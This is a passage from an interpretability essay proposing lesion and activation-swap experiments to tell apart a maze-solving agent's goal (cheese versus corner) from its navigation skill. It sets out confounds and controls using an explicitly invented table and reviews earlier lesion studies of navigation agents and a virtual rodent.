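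Here is what a clear result might look like. The numbers are invented, and assume 2,000 mazes:

| Network | Chose cheese over corner | Reached either target | Runs ending at cheese | Runs ending at corner | Runs ending at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1,330 | 570 | 100 |
| Lesion A | 0.20 | 0.93 | 372 | 1,488 | 140 |
| Lesion B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 621 | 279 | 1,100 |

Lesion A changes choice by 0.50 and competence by 0.02. Lesion B changes competence by 0.50 and choice by 0.01. Putting the sizes of these changes into Saha and colleagues' index gives 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48.

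The two measures have to be separate. An experimenter who counted only trips to the cheese would see them fall from 1,330 to 372 after lesion A and to 621 after lesion B, and might conclude that both lesions had damaged the same ability to different degrees.

Lesion A should replace the mouse's target rather than erase it. A mouse with no target would reach nothing, even if its navigation were perfect. One option is to copy activations from a run where the mouse heads for the corner into a run where it would otherwise go to the cheese. This also avoids setting activations to zero, which is unnatural. It is strictly a swap, not a lesion, but it serves the same purpose in the test.

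A result like the one in the table would be good evidence that different parts of the network affect choice and navigation. It wouldn't prove that the network has two self-contained modules, because Plaut's reading network produced a double dissociation without having any.

A further experiment could test whether natural failures involve the same parts of the network as the lesions. When the intact mouse runs past the cheese to the corner, the experimenter could replace only the activations that lesion A affects with those from a run to the cheese. If this sent the mouse to the cheese, and replacing the activations that lesion B affects did not, the natural failure would probably involve the part that lesion A damages. The experimenter could then test a mouse that gets stuck, to see whether replacing the lesion B activations gets it to the cheese and replacing the lesion A activations does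 not.

Such rescue experiments need controls. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, removing the direction associated with a type of aphasia appeared to undo 53 of 54 lesions, but removing a random direction did the same for 50 or 51. Nearly all of the 53 models counted as cured produced scrambled text.

### A changed goal is not a lower score

Arguments from double dissociation usually concern tasks that a patient can do better or worse. Going to the corner instead of the cheese is worse only by the designers' standard, so the index has to use the size of the change in choice, regardless of its direction.

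A lesion can also change individual choices without changing the average. Suppose that another mouse goes to the cheese in the 1,000 mazes where the cheese is nearby and to the corner in the other 1,000. If a lesion made the mouse choose at random, it would still go to the cheese about half the time, so the overall share would stay near 0.50 even though its choice had reversed in about 1,000 mazes. The experimenter should therefore compare choices maze by maze.

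A mouse that had only lost its preference would choose the cheese about half the time if both targets were equally easy to reach. The fall to 0.20 suggests that something else still draws it to the corner.

A single setting in the network could also produce both rows of the table. For example, weakening a signal might change the mouse's choice, while strengthening the same signal might leave it stuck. The experimenter should therefore test each lesion at several strengths and, where possible, in both directions. If lesion A changed the mouse's choice at strengths far too weak to affect navigation, a single setting would be a less likely explanation.

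### Poor navigation can look like a new preference

A mouse that navigates badly is more likely to reach nearby targets than distant ones. Suppose that lesion B gives the mouse a 5% chance of getting permanently stuck at each step, with the cheese 5 steps away and the corner 20 steps away. The mouse still sets out for the cheese in 70% of mazes. Its chance of arriving is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 if it heads for the cheese, but only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 if it heads for the corner. The measured preference for cheese is then:

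(0.7 × 0.77) / (0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.36) ≈ 0.83

The share rises from 0.70 to 0.83, although the lesion hasn't changed where the mouse is trying to go. If both targets were the same number of steps away, the mouse would be equally likely to arrive whichever one it aimed for, and the share would stay at 0.70. Straight-line distances also need to match as closely as possible, because they may affect the intact mouse's choices.

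Matching doesn't remove every bias. The 900 runs that succeed after lesion B probably come from easier mazes, and the intact mouse may have different preferences in those. The experimenter should compare the lesioned mouse's choices with the intact mouse's in exactly the same mazes, or record which way the mouse turns where the routes separate, before it has had much chance to get stuck. For lesion A, the experimenter should compare the success rate with the intact mouse's rate when it heads for the corner, since the new destination may be harder to reach than the old one.

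### Other parts may take over

Part of a network can have a role even if damaging it has no effect. The mouse's network appears to track the cheese in more places than the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found, so damaging one of those places might not change where the mouse goes.

The problem may get worse in larger networks. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged the attention and feed-forward weights of five language models with about a billion parameters each. The two kinds of damage produced slightly different mixtures of symptoms, and replacing weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Damaging one type of feed-forward weight in several layers at once made the model repeat itself in 41% of answers, compared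 with 2% after similar damage to one type of attention weight.

The test therefore needs lesions of several parts together as well as of single parts. An advantage over tests on patients is that the network's connections don't change after the damage unless someone retrains it, so any compensation comes from parts that already existed.

### A search can find what it looks for

A network has so many possible lesions that some will produce the desired result by chance. If only one random lesion in a thousand changed the network's choices but spared its navigation, a search through 10,000 would find about ten.

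The simplest protection is to choose the lesions on one set of mazes and test them on another. The new mazes should differ in more than their walls, for example in their size or where the cheese is. The aphasia lesions worked on the prompts used to find them but failed almost completely on others, so a lesion that changes the mouse's destination only in mazes like those used to find it would be weak evidence of a goal.

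The experimenter should also repeat the search with shuffled labels, as Saha and colleagues did, for example by randomly relabelling which runs went to the cheese and which to the corner. If the search still found a convincing "goal" subspace, the method would be creating the division. Repeating the procedure on networks trained from other random seeds would show whether a result depends on one unusual network.

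### Lesions to perception

We would also expect lesion A's numbers from a mouse that can't see cheese. It would go to the corner more often and navigate as well as before. To check this, the experimenter could delete the cheese from the picture and run the intact network in the same mazes. If the lesioned mouse made the same moves as the intact mouse did without cheese, the lesion might have removed the ability to see the cheese rather than a goal.

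A probe could then test whether the lesioned network still encodes the cheese's location. If it does, the lesion is less likely to have blinded the mouse to the cheese, although the rest of the network might no longer use that information. The proposed experiment in which a mouse approaches cheese under a green light and avoids it under a red one would be a better test, because blindness to cheese would eliminate both responses.

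Damage closer to the input could affect both measures. A mouse with blurred vision might miss the cheese and run into walls, so that its choice score fell to 0.40 and its success rate to 0.50. That result wouldn't be evidence against separate goal and competence circuits later in the network, because both could depend on the same image. Some agents, like those in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, judge proposed targets by estimating whether they can reach them. Damage to the part that makes this estimate could also change which target the agent chooses and how often it arrives.

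### How close researchers have come

There appears to be no published study that has run the full test on a trained agent, but several have run parts of it.

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that move through simulated rooms. One agent had to find a named object, such as a bowl. Its network had a memory of 512 units. The researchers identified the units that best predicted whether the target was visible and those that best predicted whether the way ahead was clear. They then fixed groups of these units at their average activation.

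Removing 10 target units reduced the agent's path efficiency much more than removing 50 random units or 50 units for clear paths. Removing units for clear paths reduced efficiency somewhat but increased the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more. This looks like half of a dissociation, but Dwivedi and colleagues measured only success, efficiency and episode length. These measures can't distinguish an agent that looked for a lamp instead of a bowl from one that wandered aimlessly.

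A second agent had to reach a given point in the room. Its performance dropped drastically when the researchers removed six units that carried information about the target. The agent might still have been able to navigate as well as before and only lacked a destination, so a test for separate competence has to give it another target.

*How Do You Act?* (2020) reports experiments on agents that had to swing up or balance a pole. Damage to the first layer mostly affected tasks that involved swinging up a pole, while damage to the second affected tasks that involved controlling a cart. Swinging up a pole and controlling a cart are both skills, so this result doesn't separate competence from a goal. Some lesions improved performance, possibly because they removed units that interfered with one another.

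The closest precedent is *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), in which Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a simulated rodent to do four tasks with one network. The network has a "core" module, which learns to predict reward, and a "policy" module, which controls the body. In one task, the rodent had to touch an orb with its forepaw twice, 800 milliseconds apart. It used movements such as a spinning jump to reach the orb.

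Between the two touches, Merel and colleagues fixed some of the units at their average activation. Fixing 64 units in the last layer of the policy module disrupted the spinning jump. Fixing units in the core left the jump mostly intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the orb. Imposing activity recorded during a spin on the policy module sometimes made the rodent spin, while doing so in the core mostly produced short dashes like those it made when searching.

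This resembles the pattern in the invented table, in that one lesion affected the movement and the other affected where it led. But the evidence is mostly descriptive and comes from two training seeds. The experiment also doesn't show that such a division arises on its own, because the designers built the two modules separately and the policy module's training signal didn't pass back into the core. The rodent had no rival target, so a jump that missed the orb may only have been badly aimed.
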